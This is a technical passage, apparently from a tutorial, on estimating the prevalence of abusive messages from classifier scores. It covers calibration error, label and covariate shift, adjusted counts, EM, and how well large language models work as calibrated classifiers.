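The expected calibration error (ECE) is an estimate that depends on the bins. With a single bin, it equals the absolute difference between the average score and the share of positives. Splitting bins never lowers it and can raise it, because gaps of opposite sign no longer cancel. But small bins also pick up noise. If a bin holds 30 items and each has an even chance of being positive, its share of positives will miss 0.5 by about 7 points on average, even when every score is right. Reports of ECE should therefore include the number of bins, and two classifiers are comparable only if the bins and the amount of data are similar.

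The Brier score avoids bins, but it also reflects refinement, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration, according to scikit-learn. Berta and colleagues point out that it is safe to compare a classifier's Brier scores before and after applying a map to its probabilities. A map can't add information about the items, so any improvement must come from better calibration.

### Errors that cancel

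A signed average of zero is not enough if the mix of scores may change. Suppose half of the check messages score 0.9 and 80% of them are abusive, while the other half score 0.1 and 20% of them are abusive. The average score and the prevalence are both 50%, so the signed average is zero. The ECE is also zero with one bin, but 0.1 with two bins.

Now suppose that 90% of this month's messages score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, while the share of abusive messages at each score stays the same. Then:

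PCC = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

true prevalence = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

The estimate is eight points too high, although the classifier passed the first check perfectly. The classifier is simply overconfident, with every score too close to 0 or 1, and the reliability diagram would have shown this. Temperature scaling works as well as Platt scaling here because the errors are symmetrical. Both turn 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.1 into 0.2, and PCC then gives 74%.

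### Rare classes

A bias that would be negligible for a common class can make the estimate for a rare one badly wrong. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages, or 0.1%, contain a credible threat. A mean bias of 0.1 percentage points adds another 100 to the estimated count, so PCC estimates 0.2%, double the true prevalence. The calibration error could still be as low as 0.001, which would normally be considered excellent.

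Such a bias is also hard to detect. A random check set of 500 messages would more likely than not contain no threats. It takes about 4,000 labelled messages for a bias of 0.1 percentage points to equal two standard errors. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* similarly reports that conversations showing signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in how the company measures them can significantly change the prevalence it reports.

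The problem already appears at prevalences well above 0.1%. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* tested a classifier that detects 19 values, such as security or achievement, in news articles and party manifestos. Its raw probabilities had a calibration error of only 0.012, but their average overcounted the values by 14%. After Platt scaling, the total over all 19 values was correct. Each value appears in about 3% of sentences on average, so a bias of 0.4 percentage points is enough to cause a 14% overcount. For rare classes, it is therefore better to report the bias as a percentage of the prevalence than in percentage points.

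### Card and Smith's experiments

In 2018, Card and Smith tested whether to choose a classifier for its calibration, rather than correct its probabilities afterwards. They used logistic regression on words and short phrases, with a penalty on large weights. People usually try several penalty strengths and pick the one with the best accuracy or F1. Card and Smith instead picked the one with the lowest calibration error on held-out data. They tried 11 strengths in five-fold cross-validation and averaged the estimates of the five resulting models. To avoid depending on one set of bins, they computed the calibration error with each number of bins from three to seven, putting equal numbers of examples in each bin, and averaged the results.

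They compared this calibrated PCC with six alternatives:

- CC
- PCC tuned for F1
- PCC after Platt scaling
- an adjusted count
- a method that gives more weight to training items resembling the target
- the share of positives in the training sample, with no classifier at all

The last of these assumes that nothing has changed, so a method that can't beat it isn't worth using.

In each of the four datasets, the target came from a later period than the source.

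| Dataset | What they estimated | Kind of label | Source and target | Training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Share that frame an issue in a given way, e.g. as a moral question | Extrinsic | Before 2009; 2009–2012 | 500 or 2,000 |
| Amazon reviews | Share of readers who find a review helpful | Extrinsic | Consecutive years | 500 or 4,000 |
| Yelp reviews | Share that come from one of two cities | Intrinsic | Consecutive years | 500 or 4,000 |
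| Tweets | Share with positive sentiment, judged by emoticons that they then removed | Intrinsic | Consecutive days | 500 or 4,000 |

CC did worse on average than the training share in every setting, and PCC tuned for F1 also did worse when there were only 500 labels. Averaging probabilities was therefore not enough by itself to improve on the training share when the labelled sample was small.

On the extrinsic datasets, calibrated PCC had the lowest average error at both sample sizes. For the news articles with 500 labels, it was significantly better than every alternative except Platt scaling. With 2,000 labels, its lead over PCC tuned for F1 was no longer significant. The adjusted count, which assumes label shift, did even worse than CC on these datasets. The reweighting method was mediocre, perhaps because it doesn't correct miscalibration.

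No method was clearly best on the intrinsic datasets. The adjusted count should have had the advantage there, but it did poorly with 500 labels. With 4,000, it beat CC but didn't stand out from the other methods. Calibrated PCC and Platt scaling were competitive. Card and Smith think this was partly because the proportions changed little from one period to the next, so ignoring label shift did little harm.

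To test this, they created a large label shift artificially. They trained on 5,000 tweets, 62.5% of them positive, and dropped positive or negative tweets from the target until its positive share ranged from about 45% to 80%. The adjusted count was far more accurate than PCC tuned for F1 when the shift was large, but not when it was small. They doubted that artificial shifts represent real ones well, since the changes in their real data were mostly small.

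In their last experiment, Card and Smith tested whether a classifier helps at all when people can label a random sample of the target. They simulated 20,000 documents with 10,000 possible features and made conditions ideal for PCC, including the correct model form and penalty. Over 200 repetitions, the share of positives in a random sample was more accurate than PCC trained on the same sample, at every size from about 100 to 10,000 labels. PCC has to learn thousands of weights, while the sample share estimates a single number. With 500 labels and a prevalence of 27%, the sample share's standard error is √(0.27 × 0.73 / 500), or about 2 percentage points, however complicated the texts are. They therefore recommend plain random sampling whenever the target can be labelled.

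These experiments support calibration for extrinsic labels, but they don't show that tuning a model for calibration beats fitting a calibration map afterwards, since Platt scaling did nearly as well. All methods still made large errors on some tasks. Logistic regression is also relatively well calibrated to begin with, more so than the models many researchers now use.

### Language models as classifiers

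A researcher can now ask a large language model whether a message is abusive without training anything, but the answer is a label and PCC needs a score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer (token probability) from the confidence it expresses when asked (stated confidence). Either can serve as a score once it is converted to a probability that the message is abusive. A confidence of 0.9 in "abusive" is a score of 0.9, and a confidence of 0.9 in "civil" is a score of 0.1. Many commercial services don't give access to token probabilities, so researchers using them have to rely on stated confidence or ask the same question several times and count the answers.

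Neither kind of score is reliably calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training on text, but that later training to follow instructions and please human raters worsens calibration. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (2025) describes the resulting probabilities as "spiky", with nearly all the weight on a few answers. Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

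Calibration errors can be large in content moderation. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) tested a language model on 142,658 comments without giving it any examples. When the model gave a 0.97 probability that a comment was toxic, only 49% of human raters agreed on average. Its ECE was 0.33 on natural traffic. Isotonic regression fitted on a very large labelled set reduced this to 0.13, which is still a substantial error.

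Researchers disagree about which kind of score is better. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that stated confidence was better calibrated for every moderation model it tested, although the models gave it on a coarse scale from 1 to 10. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found the two about equally well calibrated on exam questions in English, but stated confidence was worse in African languages, with an ECE of 0.561 against 0.429.

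Part of the disagreement may come from how people measure token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the text before them. The average token score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The change reversed which kind of score was better calibrated in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. These were question-answering tasks, but the result matters for PCC because PCC uses the average score as its estimate. A calibration map is only valid for the exact model and prompt used to fit it.

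A model's stated confidence can take only a few distinct values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked the model Qwen3-32B to classify sentences from film reviews. It used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. This makes it harder to set a threshold, but PCC can work with a few distinct scores if they are calibrated. Having few scores also makes binning simple, because each combination of label and confidence can be its own bin.

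The same study shows that a published ECE may reveal little. Over four datasets, randomly generated confidence values had an ECE of 0.223, which was better than both stated confidence (0.235) and token probabilities (0.283).

Studies of language models also usually measure a different kind of calibration. They compare the confidence in the chosen label with the share of labels that are correct, whereas PCC needs the score for the positive class to match the share of positives. A model can be calibrated in the first sense but not the second. Suppose a model labels 500 messages abusive and 500 civil, always with a confidence of 0.9. All of the "civil" labels are correct, but only 400 of the "abusive" ones are. The model is right 90% of the time, matching its confidence, so its ECE is zero. PCC estimates the prevalence of abuse as 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%, but the true prevalence is 40%.

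Real models make lopsided errors like these. In *Safety-Flag*, Llama-3.1-8B flagged too much, with an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items but 0.730 on harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall ECE of the ranked models but missed more of the harmful content than any other.

When a language model gives poor probabilities, it can be used only to produce labels for training another classifier. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, had language models infer people's ethnicity from their names, then trained a small classifier on those labels and obtained well-calibrated probabilities in tests. But the small classifier may also learn the language model's mistakes. If the language model flags too many messages, the classifier's probabilities will be too high as well. In the study of human values, labels from the model Gemma-2-9B overcounted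 by 61% or 86% when it worked from a prompt, and undercounted by 54% after further training on the task.

Newer models haven't removed the need for human labels. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for probabilities on news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. On the two datasets where several people had judged the same text, the probabilities were closer to the spread of human judgements than the models' labels were. But the uncorrected probabilities beat the labels in only five of nine comparisons when used to estimate differences between groups, such as platforms or years. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) calls calibrated probabilities from language models an open challenge and suggests research on how much of a project's labelling budget should go to Platt scaling. With a language model, the platform's staff wouldn't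 need to label the 1,000 training messages, but they would still need to label the 500 for the calibration map and the 500 for the check.

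## When the class proportions change

Suppose a feud on the platform causes label shift, raising the share of abusive messages from 27% to 50% without changing what the messages in each class are like. The running example's classifier was perfectly calibrated at 27% prevalence, but the PCC estimate is now only 34%.

### The old prevalence inside every score

If half of all messages are abusive instead of about a quarter, an ambiguous message like "Nice one, genius" is more likely to be an insult. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let p be the source prevalence, f₁(x) the frequency of input x among abusive messages, and f₀(x) its frequency among civil ones. On the source,

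P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x) = [p / (1 − p)] × [f₁(x) / f₀(x)]

The left side is the odds that the message is abusive. On the right, f₁(x) / f₀(x) is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the text points to abuse. Label shift doesn't change this ratio. The other factor, p / (1 − p), is the odds of abuse before anyone has read the message. A score calibrated on the source combines the two, so it is no longer calibrated when the prevalence changes.

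If the new prevalence q is known, each score can be updated by multiplying its odds by q / (1 − q) and dividing them by p / (1 − p), where p is the old prevalence. When the prevalence goes from 27% to 50%, this multiplies the odds by 2.70. A score of 0.4 has odds of 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67, which become 1.80, or a probability of 0.64. The table shows what happens to 1,000 messages, with rounded counts.

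| Score | Messages before | Share abusive before | Messages during the feud | Share abusive during the feud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 10% | 481 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 300 | 40% | 346 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 90% | 174 | 96% |

Every score is now too low, so the gaps can't cancel. PCC does rise, because more messages have high scores, but it still counts each message at its old probability:

PCC = 0.481 × 0.1 + 0.346 × 0.4 + 0.174 × 0.9 = 34%

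### How far the average falls short

Let a be the average score of the positives and b the average score of the negatives. As Moreo notes, any quantity computed from the input alone keeps its distribution within each class under label shift. The values of a and b are therefore the same on the source and the target, and only the mix of the two classes changes:

source: p × a + (1 − p) × b = p, **because the scores are calibrated on the source**

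target: q × a + (1 − q) × b = PCC

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

PCC − p = (a − b) × (q − p)

PCC therefore moves by only a − b times the true change in prevalence. In the running example, 60 of the 270 abusive messages score 0.1, 120 score 0.4 and 90 score 0.9, so a = (6 + 48 + 81) / 270 = 0.50. The scores of the 730 civil messages also add up to 135, so b = 135 / 730 = 0.185 and a − b = 0.315. When the prevalence rises by 23 points, PCC rises by 0.315 × 23 = 7.2 points, from 27% to 34.2%.

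For calibrated scores, a − b depends only on how spread out the scores are. A share v of the items that score v are positive, so a = E[s²] / p and b = E[s(1 − s)] / (1 − p), where the averages are over the source. Since E[s] = p, subtracting and simplifying gives

a − b = (E[s²] − p²) / [p(1 − p)] = variance of the scores / [p(1 − p)]

In the running example this is 0.0621 / 0.1971, which is again 0.315. Tasche (2014) proved this relation in *Exact fit of simple finite mixture models* and described the ratio as a form of R². The denominator p(1 − p) is the variance of the labels, so a − b is the share of that variance that the scores explain.

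Accuracy therefore matters much more under label shift than it did when the scores were calibrated on the target. Before the feud, the constant classifier, the one in the running example and the perfect one all gave an estimate of 27%. During the feud, the constant classifier still gives 27%, while the running example gives 34% and the perfect classifier 50%. Even with a good classifier, PCC misses much of the change. Suppose the source is half positive, and a calibrated classifier scores half of the items 0.9 and the other half 0.1. It labels 90% of them correctly, but a − b is only 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, so PCC captures only 64% of any change in prevalence.

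The people who build the training set can also cause label shift. To help a classifier learn a rare class, they often discard negatives until the two classes are the same size. If the classifier above came from such a balanced set and the true prevalence is 5%, PCC gives 50 − 0.64 × 45 = 21%, about four times the true value. If they know the original proportions, they can correct the scores with the odds formula before averaging. This makes the scores right for the original collection, but not for a later one with a different prevalence.

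The PCC estimate still moves in the right direction under label shift, as long as a is greater than b. A chart of monthly estimates would show the feud starting and ending in the right months, but its peak would be less than a third of its true height. Such a chart could be used to tell whether abuse has increased, but not how much there is.

### Undoing the shrinkage

The equation for the target can be solved for q. The result is the probabilistic adjusted count (PACC):

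PACC = (PCC − b) / (a − b)

During the feud, this gives (0.3425 − 0.1849) / (0.5 − 0.1849) = 50%, the true prevalence. Bella and colleagues proposed this "very simple scaling" in 2010. To use it, the platform's staff would run the classifier on labelled messages that it wasn't trained on, average the scores separately for abusive and civil messages, and put the two averages into the formula.

The same correction works for labels. The adjusted count (ACC) replaces PCC with CC, a with the true positive rate (the share of positives the classifier labels positive), and b with the false positive rate (the share of negatives it labels positive). With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels 17.35% of the messages abusive during the feud. Its true positive rate is 33.33% and its false positive rate is 1.37%, so ACC = (17.35 − 1.37) / (33.33 − 1.37) = 50%. Tasche (2017), in *Fisher consistency for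 prior probability shift*, traces this formula to at least the 1960s. Machine learning researchers rediscovered it in 2018 as "black box shift estimation".

Neither correction needs calibrated scores. Tasche (2024) points out in *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation* that the same linear equation holds for any function of the input, because the function's average within each class stays the same under label shift. If the scores are all too high, for example, PCC, a and b rise together, and the errors cancel. One can also compute a − b from the variance of the scores, which gives the same answer as PACC when the source posteriors are exact. This formula fails when the scores are miscalibrated, so measuring a and b from labels is safer.

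The weakness of both corrections is that they divide by a − b, which magnifies every error in the numerator. Dividing by 0.315 roughly triples an error. If a − b were 0.05, an error of one percentage point in PCC would become an error of 20 points in the estimate.

The labelled data also limit how precisely one can measure a and b. Suppose the staff use 500 labelled messages, of which 135 are abusive. The standard error of a is then about 2.6 points, and that of b about 0.8. With a very large target, the standard error of PACC is approximately

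√[q² × (standard error of a)² + (1 − q)² × (standard error of b)²] / (a − b)

which comes to 4.4 points at a prevalence of 50%. That is a large uncertainty, but much smaller than PCC's error of 16 points. If the prevalence had stayed at 27%, PACC would still have a standard error of 2.9 points, while PCC would need no correction. The uncertainty is worse for rare classes, because a then depends on only a few positives.

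The threshold also affects the precision of ACC. Jerome Friedman suggested labelling an item positive when its score exceeds the source prevalence. Tasche shows that, with exact posteriors, this gives the largest denominator among all functions with values between 0 and 1. In the running example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.27 raises the denominator from 0.32 to 0.52 and reduces the standard error from 6.4 points to 4.1. PACC's standard error is only slightly higher, at 4.4 points, even though its denominator is much smaller, because scores vary less than 0/1 labels do. A large denominator helps but doesn't guarantee the smallest error, and Tasche criticises a description of Friedman's method that equates the two.

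Estimates from ACC and PACC can fall below 0% or above 100%. If PCC were 15% in some month, PACC would be (0.15 − 0.185) / 0.315, or −11%. The usual response is to report 0%, but Tasche warns that an impossible value can also be a sign that the change isn't label shift. Large disagreements between the estimates from different classifiers can be a sign of this too, because under label shift they should all match apart from sampling error.

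### The expectation-maximisation method

PACC uses only the average score, but the individual scores contain more information. In 2002, Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker popularised an expectation-maximisation (EM) method that uses all of them. It is based on a circular relationship. Anyone who knew the new prevalence could update each score with Bayes' rule, and anyone who had the updated scores could average them to get the new prevalence. EM starts with a guess and alternates between the two steps:

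1. Start with the source prevalence as the current estimate q.
2. Update every score s to (q/p)s / [(q/p)s + ((1 − q)/(1 − p))(1 − s)], which is the odds formula written in terms of probabilities.
3. Average the updated scores to get a new q.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until q stops changing.

In the first round q equals p, so the scores don't change and their average is the PCC estimate. Stopping EM after one round therefore gives this estimate. The table shows how the estimate changes during the feud.

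| Round | Estimate at the start | 0.1 becomes | 0.4 becomes | 0.9 becomes | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0% | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.900 | 34.2% |
| 2 | 34.2% | 0.135 | 0.484 | 0.927 | 39.3% |
| 3 | 39.3% | 0.163 | 0.539 | 0.940 | 42.8% |
| 10 | 49.3% | 0.226 | 0.636 | 0.959 | 49.5% |

The estimate settles at 50%, where the updated scores are 0.23, 0.64 and 0.96. These match the true shares of abusive messages during the feud, so EM also produces scores that are calibrated on the target, and its estimate is their average.

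EM searches for the prevalence that makes the observed inputs most likely, given how the inputs in each class were distributed on the source. Alexandari and colleagues proved that this likelihood is a concave function of the class proportions, so EM can't get stuck on a lower peak. Unlike PACC's estimates, EM's are always between 0% and 100%. But EM can be slow, and it moves away from the source prevalence gradually, so stopping too early leaves some of the shrinkage in place. With two classes, one can avoid this problem by solving directly for the prevalence q at which the average of (R − 1) / (1 + q(R − 1)) over the target is zero, where R is each item's likelihood ratio.

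Tasche proved that both ACC and EM recover the true prevalence under label shift when the data are unlimited. He also showed that CDE-Iterate does not. Like EM, CDE-Iterate updates its estimate in rounds, but it adjusts the classifier's threshold and counts labels instead of adjusting and averaging scores.

### Why EM needs calibrated scores

EM divides the old prevalence out of each score and treats the result as the likelihood ratio. This works only if the score is the correct probability on the source. The overconfident version of the running example's classifier gives every message a score of 0 or 1. Multiplying the odds leaves both scores unchanged, so EM stops at the share of messages that score 1, which is 17.4% during the feud. PACC still gives 50%, because for this classifier a and b are the true and false positive rates.

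Scores with the wrong average can cause even larger errors. In an earlier example, temperature scaling gave 800 messages a score of 0.18 and 200 a score of 0.82, so the average score was 30.8% when the prevalence was only 18%. If EM runs on the same messages with p set to 18%, there is no shift to find. But a score of 0.18 equals p, so it counts as no evidence either way, while a score of 0.82 counts as strong evidence of abuse. Since no score counts as evidence that a message is civil, the estimate climbs towards 100%.

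Alexandari and colleagues proposed two remedies. One is to set p to the average score on held-out source data instead of the share of positive labels. They proved that, when nothing has changed and there are enough data, EM returns to p only if p is set this way. In the example, EM would start and stop at 30.8%, so it would correctly show no change but still give the wrong prevalence.

Their other remedy, bias-corrected temperature scaling, adjusts the scores themselves by adding a shift for each class. In the example this is Platt scaling, which brings the average score to 18%, so both ways of setting p give the same value and EM gives the right answer.

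Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, measured the effect of this correction. They trained a neural network on photographs in ten classes and created extreme label shifts in the test data. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, of the estimated ratio of target to source prevalence for each class, with 2,500 calibration items. The adjusted count is a multiclass version of PACC that dampens unstable estimates.

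| Calibration | Adjusted count | EM | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Temperature scaling | 5.0 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

Calibration barely affects the adjusted count but cuts EM's error by more than three quarters. Without bias correction, EM is much less accurate than the adjusted count, but with it EM is more accurate. Zhang and colleagues disagree with Alexandari and colleagues about how to set the source prevalence. When the scores were uncalibrated or had only a simple calibration, Zhang and colleagues got better results using the share of positive labels than using the average score.

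Zhang and colleagues propose a new method, LEIP. It first counts the labels of the items the classifier is most confident about. It then works through the rest in order of confidence, updating each score with the class proportions counted so far and adding the resulting label to the count. After bias-corrected temperature scaling, LEIP beat EM in all 18 settings they tested, across photographs and handwritten digits. But it assumes that the classifier is accurate and highly confident about most items, which is reasonable for clear photographs but less so for messages that even people find ambiguous.

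### How the methods compare

In *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2025) tested 24 methods on 40 datasets. For two-class problems, they varied the training prevalence from 5% to 90% and the test prevalence from 0% to 90%, and drew ten samples for each combination. Most methods that needed a classifier used the same logistic regression with default settings. The table gives the average error in prevalence for some of the methods. These errors are half the published figures, which add up the errors for both classes.

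| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Median sweep (the best of the 24) | 4.4 |
| PACC | 5.4 |
| EM | 6.7 |
| ACC | 16 |
| PCC | 24 |
| CC | 26 |

PCC came 21st. Always reporting the training prevalence would have given an average error of about 35 points over these combinations, so PCC removed only about a third of that error. That reduction is close to what the shrinkage formula predicts for the classifier in the running example. Forman's median sweep computes ACC estimates at many thresholds, discards those with a denominator below 0.25, and takes the median of the rest.

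Results for individual datasets also fit the formula. On a dataset of mushrooms, which the classifier could separate almost perfectly, PCC's average error was 2.7 points. On about 103,000 results from the video game Dota 2, which were very hard to predict, PCC's error was 34 points, hardly better than reporting the training prevalence. ACC's error there was 54 points, but PACC's was only 2.4. PACC can correct even a weak classifier with that much data, but on a dataset of 1,473 people's choices of contraception, which were also hard to predict, PACC's error was 17 points.

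Schumacher and colleagues created every change by sampling each class separately, which makes the label shift assumption true by design. The comparison therefore favours methods that correct for label shift. PCC's low rank is strong evidence against using it under large label shifts, but not under other kinds of change.

EM's middling result is probably due to poor calibration. In a separate test on product reviews, Schumacher and colleagues tuned each method on 1,000 collections with known class proportions, and EM became one of the two best methods when there were two classes. Even after tuning, PCC did worse than almost all the other methods did with their default settings.

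Researchers disagree about the value of a more accurate classifier. *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift* (2021) concludes from theory that accurate classifiers and maximum likelihood both matter for efficient estimates. Schumacher and colleagues found that tuning classifiers for accuracy rarely helped the best two-class methods but did help CC and PCC. The shrinkage formula explains why it helped PCC, since a better classifier raises a − b, which is PCC's only protection against label shift.

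Several of the best methods use the full distribution of scores instead of only their average. In the running example, the shares of messages scoring 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 are 22%, 44% and 33% among abusive messages and 74%, 25% and 1% among civil ones. During the feud, the shares among all messages are 48%, 35% and 17%, which is what an equal mix of the two classes would give. Distribution-matching methods search for the mix that best fits the observed scores. They differ mainly in how they describe the distributions and measure the fit.

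*Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis* (Moreo, González and del Coz, 2026) refines one of these methods, KDEy. KDEy describes each class with smooth curves instead of a histogram, but some of each curve extends into impossible values, such as probabilities below zero. The new version avoids this. In tests on 42 datasets of text, tables and images, again with artificial label shift, it had the best average rank of six methods at 1.9, followed by KDEy at 2.2, EM at 2.5, ACC at 4.1, CC at 4.6 and PCC in last place at 5.7. The new version's lead over KDEy was not statistically significant.

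Moreo and colleagues also tested 95% intervals around the estimates. For PCC they used the bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on resampled data. The share of PCC's intervals that contained the true prevalence differed from 95% by 52 points on average, compared with about 3 points for the new method after calibration. PCC's intervals were also the narrowest of any method tested. The bootstrap measures how much the average score varies by chance, but under label shift most of PCC's error is the shrinkage, which is nearly the same in every resample.

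## When the mix of inputs changes: why calibrated scores may still mislead

In an election month, the platform carries more messages about politics and fewer about cooking, but readers judge any given message as they did last year. This is an example of covariate shift. To isolate the effect of the score itself, we assume that the staff have unlimited labelled messages from last year, and that these include every kind of message that occurs this month (full coverage). Tasche (2026) calls the full coverage assumption rather strong in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited*, and real collections often violate it.

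Write η(x) for the true posterior of input x, and E_S and E_T for averages over the source and the target. Then:

target prevalence = E_T[P_T(Y = 1 | X)], by the law of total expectation

= E_T[η(X)], **because covariate shift leaves the true posterior unchanged**

Averaging the true posterior therefore gives the exact prevalence for any new mix of messages, but a score that is calibrated only on the source may give a wrong estimate when the mix changes.

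### Two groups with the same score

Suppose a classifier gives every message a score of 0.3. Half of last year's messages belong to group A (cooking), where 10% are abusive, and half to group B (elections), where 50% are. Overall, 30% of the messages are abusive, so the score is perfectly calibrated on the source. This month, group B makes up 80% of the messages:

true prevalence = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%

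PCC = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 30%

A score of 0.3 now corresponds to a 42% chance of abuse, even though no individual message has changed. If group A had grown to 80% instead, the true prevalence would be 18% and PCC would still give 30%.

A calibration map can't solve this problem, because it gives every message that scores 0.3 the same new score. The change can't be detected from the target's scores either, since all scores are 0.3 in both months. A classifier that scores group A 0.1 and group B 0.5 is also perfectly calibrated on the source, and its average correctly rises to 42%. A reliability diagram on last year's data would not distinguish the two classifiers, because both would lie exactly on the diagonal.

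### Differences hidden within a score

The Brier score does distinguish the two classifiers. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, build on earlier work that splits its expected value into three parts:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The grouping loss is the average squared distance between an item's true posterior and the average posterior of all items with the same score. In the example, every message's true posterior is 0.2 away from the average of 0.3, so the grouping loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The irreducible loss comes from the randomness that remains even when the true posterior is known, and here it is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.17. The calibration loss is zero, so the total is 0.21. The classifier that scores the groups 0.1 and 0.5 has zero calibration loss and zero grouping loss, so its total is 0.17.

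The grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody knows the true posteriors, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They take items with similar scores, use half of them to train a decision tree that divides them into regions, and compare the share of positives across those regions in the other half. This comparison misses any differences within a region.

They applied this method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but substantial loss for most of the classifiers on a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same objects. After isotonic regression, one network was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident on some of these images and underconfident on others. They also tested a language model trained to recognise five topics in questions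 from Yahoo Answers, and found grouping loss on five new topics but not on the original five. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same measure to language models' confidence in their answers.

These tests used inputs unlike the training data, so poor coverage may explain part of the result. But even with complete coverage, a low grouping loss on the source doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate on the target. If a group makes up 1% of the source and its scores are 0.4 too low, it adds only 0.01 × 0.4² = 0.0016 to the Brier score. If that group grows to half of the target, it lowers PCC's estimate by 20 percentage points.

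### What a score must preserve

A score compresses a whole message into one number. Tasche proved in 2022 exactly when such a compression is safe. Let T(x) be any compressed version of the input, such as a score, a label or a few of the original features. Covariate shift on the full inputs carries over to T for every fully covered target if and only if, on the source,

P(Y = 1 | T(X)) = P(Y = 1 | X)

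Statisticians call such a T sufficient. It keeps all the information in the input about the label, although it may discard everything else.

One direction of the proof is simple. If T is sufficient, all inputs with the same value of T have the same true posterior, so changing the mix among them doesn't change the share of positives at that value.

For the other direction, suppose that some inputs with the same value of T have different posteriors. One can then build a target from only the inputs with the higher posteriors. This is a covariate shift with full coverage, because it only removes inputs, but it raises the share of positives at that value of T. In the example, the share at 0.3 would rise from 30% to 50% if the target contained only election messages.

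A score is sufficient if messages with the same score have the same true posterior, even if the score doesn't equal that posterior. If every score were the square of the true posterior, for instance, a calibration map could recover the posterior by taking the square root.

The theorem also applies to information that never reaches the classifier. Card and Smith's case for PCC with extrinsic labels depends on annotators responding only to the text. Suppose the platform's staff read whole threads but trained the classifier on single messages. "Nice one, genius" may be an insult in 70% of hostile threads and 10% of friendly ones. If hostile threads become more common, the true probability of an insult given the whole thread stays the same, but the probability given the message alone rises. To rely on covariate shift, the staff should give the classifier the same information that the annotators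 used.

Label shift doesn't have this weakness, because it carries over to anything computed from the inputs.

### Why hard labels are not enough

Under covariate shift, it is tempting to look for an equally simple correction for hard labels. The staff could measure what share of the messages labelled abusive last year were abusive, and what share of those labelled civil were. They could then apply these two shares to this month's labels:

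estimate = (share labelled abusive × share of those that are abusive) + (share labelled civil × share of those that are abusive)

Tasche shows how this fails with an example in which the input is a single number, x. On the source, 30% of items are positive. Among the positives, x has a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1, and among the negatives it has mean 0 and the same standard deviation. By Bayes' rule, the true posterior is

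η(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(1.97 − 1.5x))

On the target, x is normally distributed with mean 2.5 and variance 1.4725, the same as the overall variance on the source. The true posterior for each x is unchanged, and its average over the target is 76%, the true prevalence.

Suppose the classifier labels an item positive when its true posterior is above 0.5, which happens when x is above 1.31. No other rule based on x gives more accurate labels. The table shows the results.

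| Label | Share of the target | Positive on the source | Positive on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 72% | 85% |
| Negative | 16% | 17% | 30% |

Applying the source's shares gives 0.84 × 72% + 0.16 × 17%, or about 63%, which is 13 points too low. Both shares are higher on the target because x tends to be higher there, even among items with the same label. The items labelled positive are further above the threshold, and those labelled negative are closer to it.

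Changing the threshold doesn't help. Tasche plotted this estimate for a range of thresholds, and it peaked at about 65%, below the true prevalence. The ordinary adjusted count (ACC) does even worse because it assumes label shift. With a threshold of 1.31, the true positive rate is 57% and the false positive rate is 9%, so ACC gives about 155%.

According to the theorem, a hard label supports this correction for every covered target only if the label is sufficient. The true posterior could then have at most two values, because the label has only two. This is impossible if the inputs include a continuous measurement related to the class, as x is here.

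Averaging an item's hard labels over many thresholds can recover the posterior that a single label discards. An item with a true posterior of 0.7 is labelled positive at 70% of thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its labels average 0.7. Averaging CC over these thresholds therefore gives the same result as averaging the posteriors. Tasche suggested estimating prevalence this way with a large set of classifiers, each trained for a different balance between false positives and false negatives, but noted in 2022 that nobody had tested the idea thoroughly.

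### Weaker conditions for particular shifts

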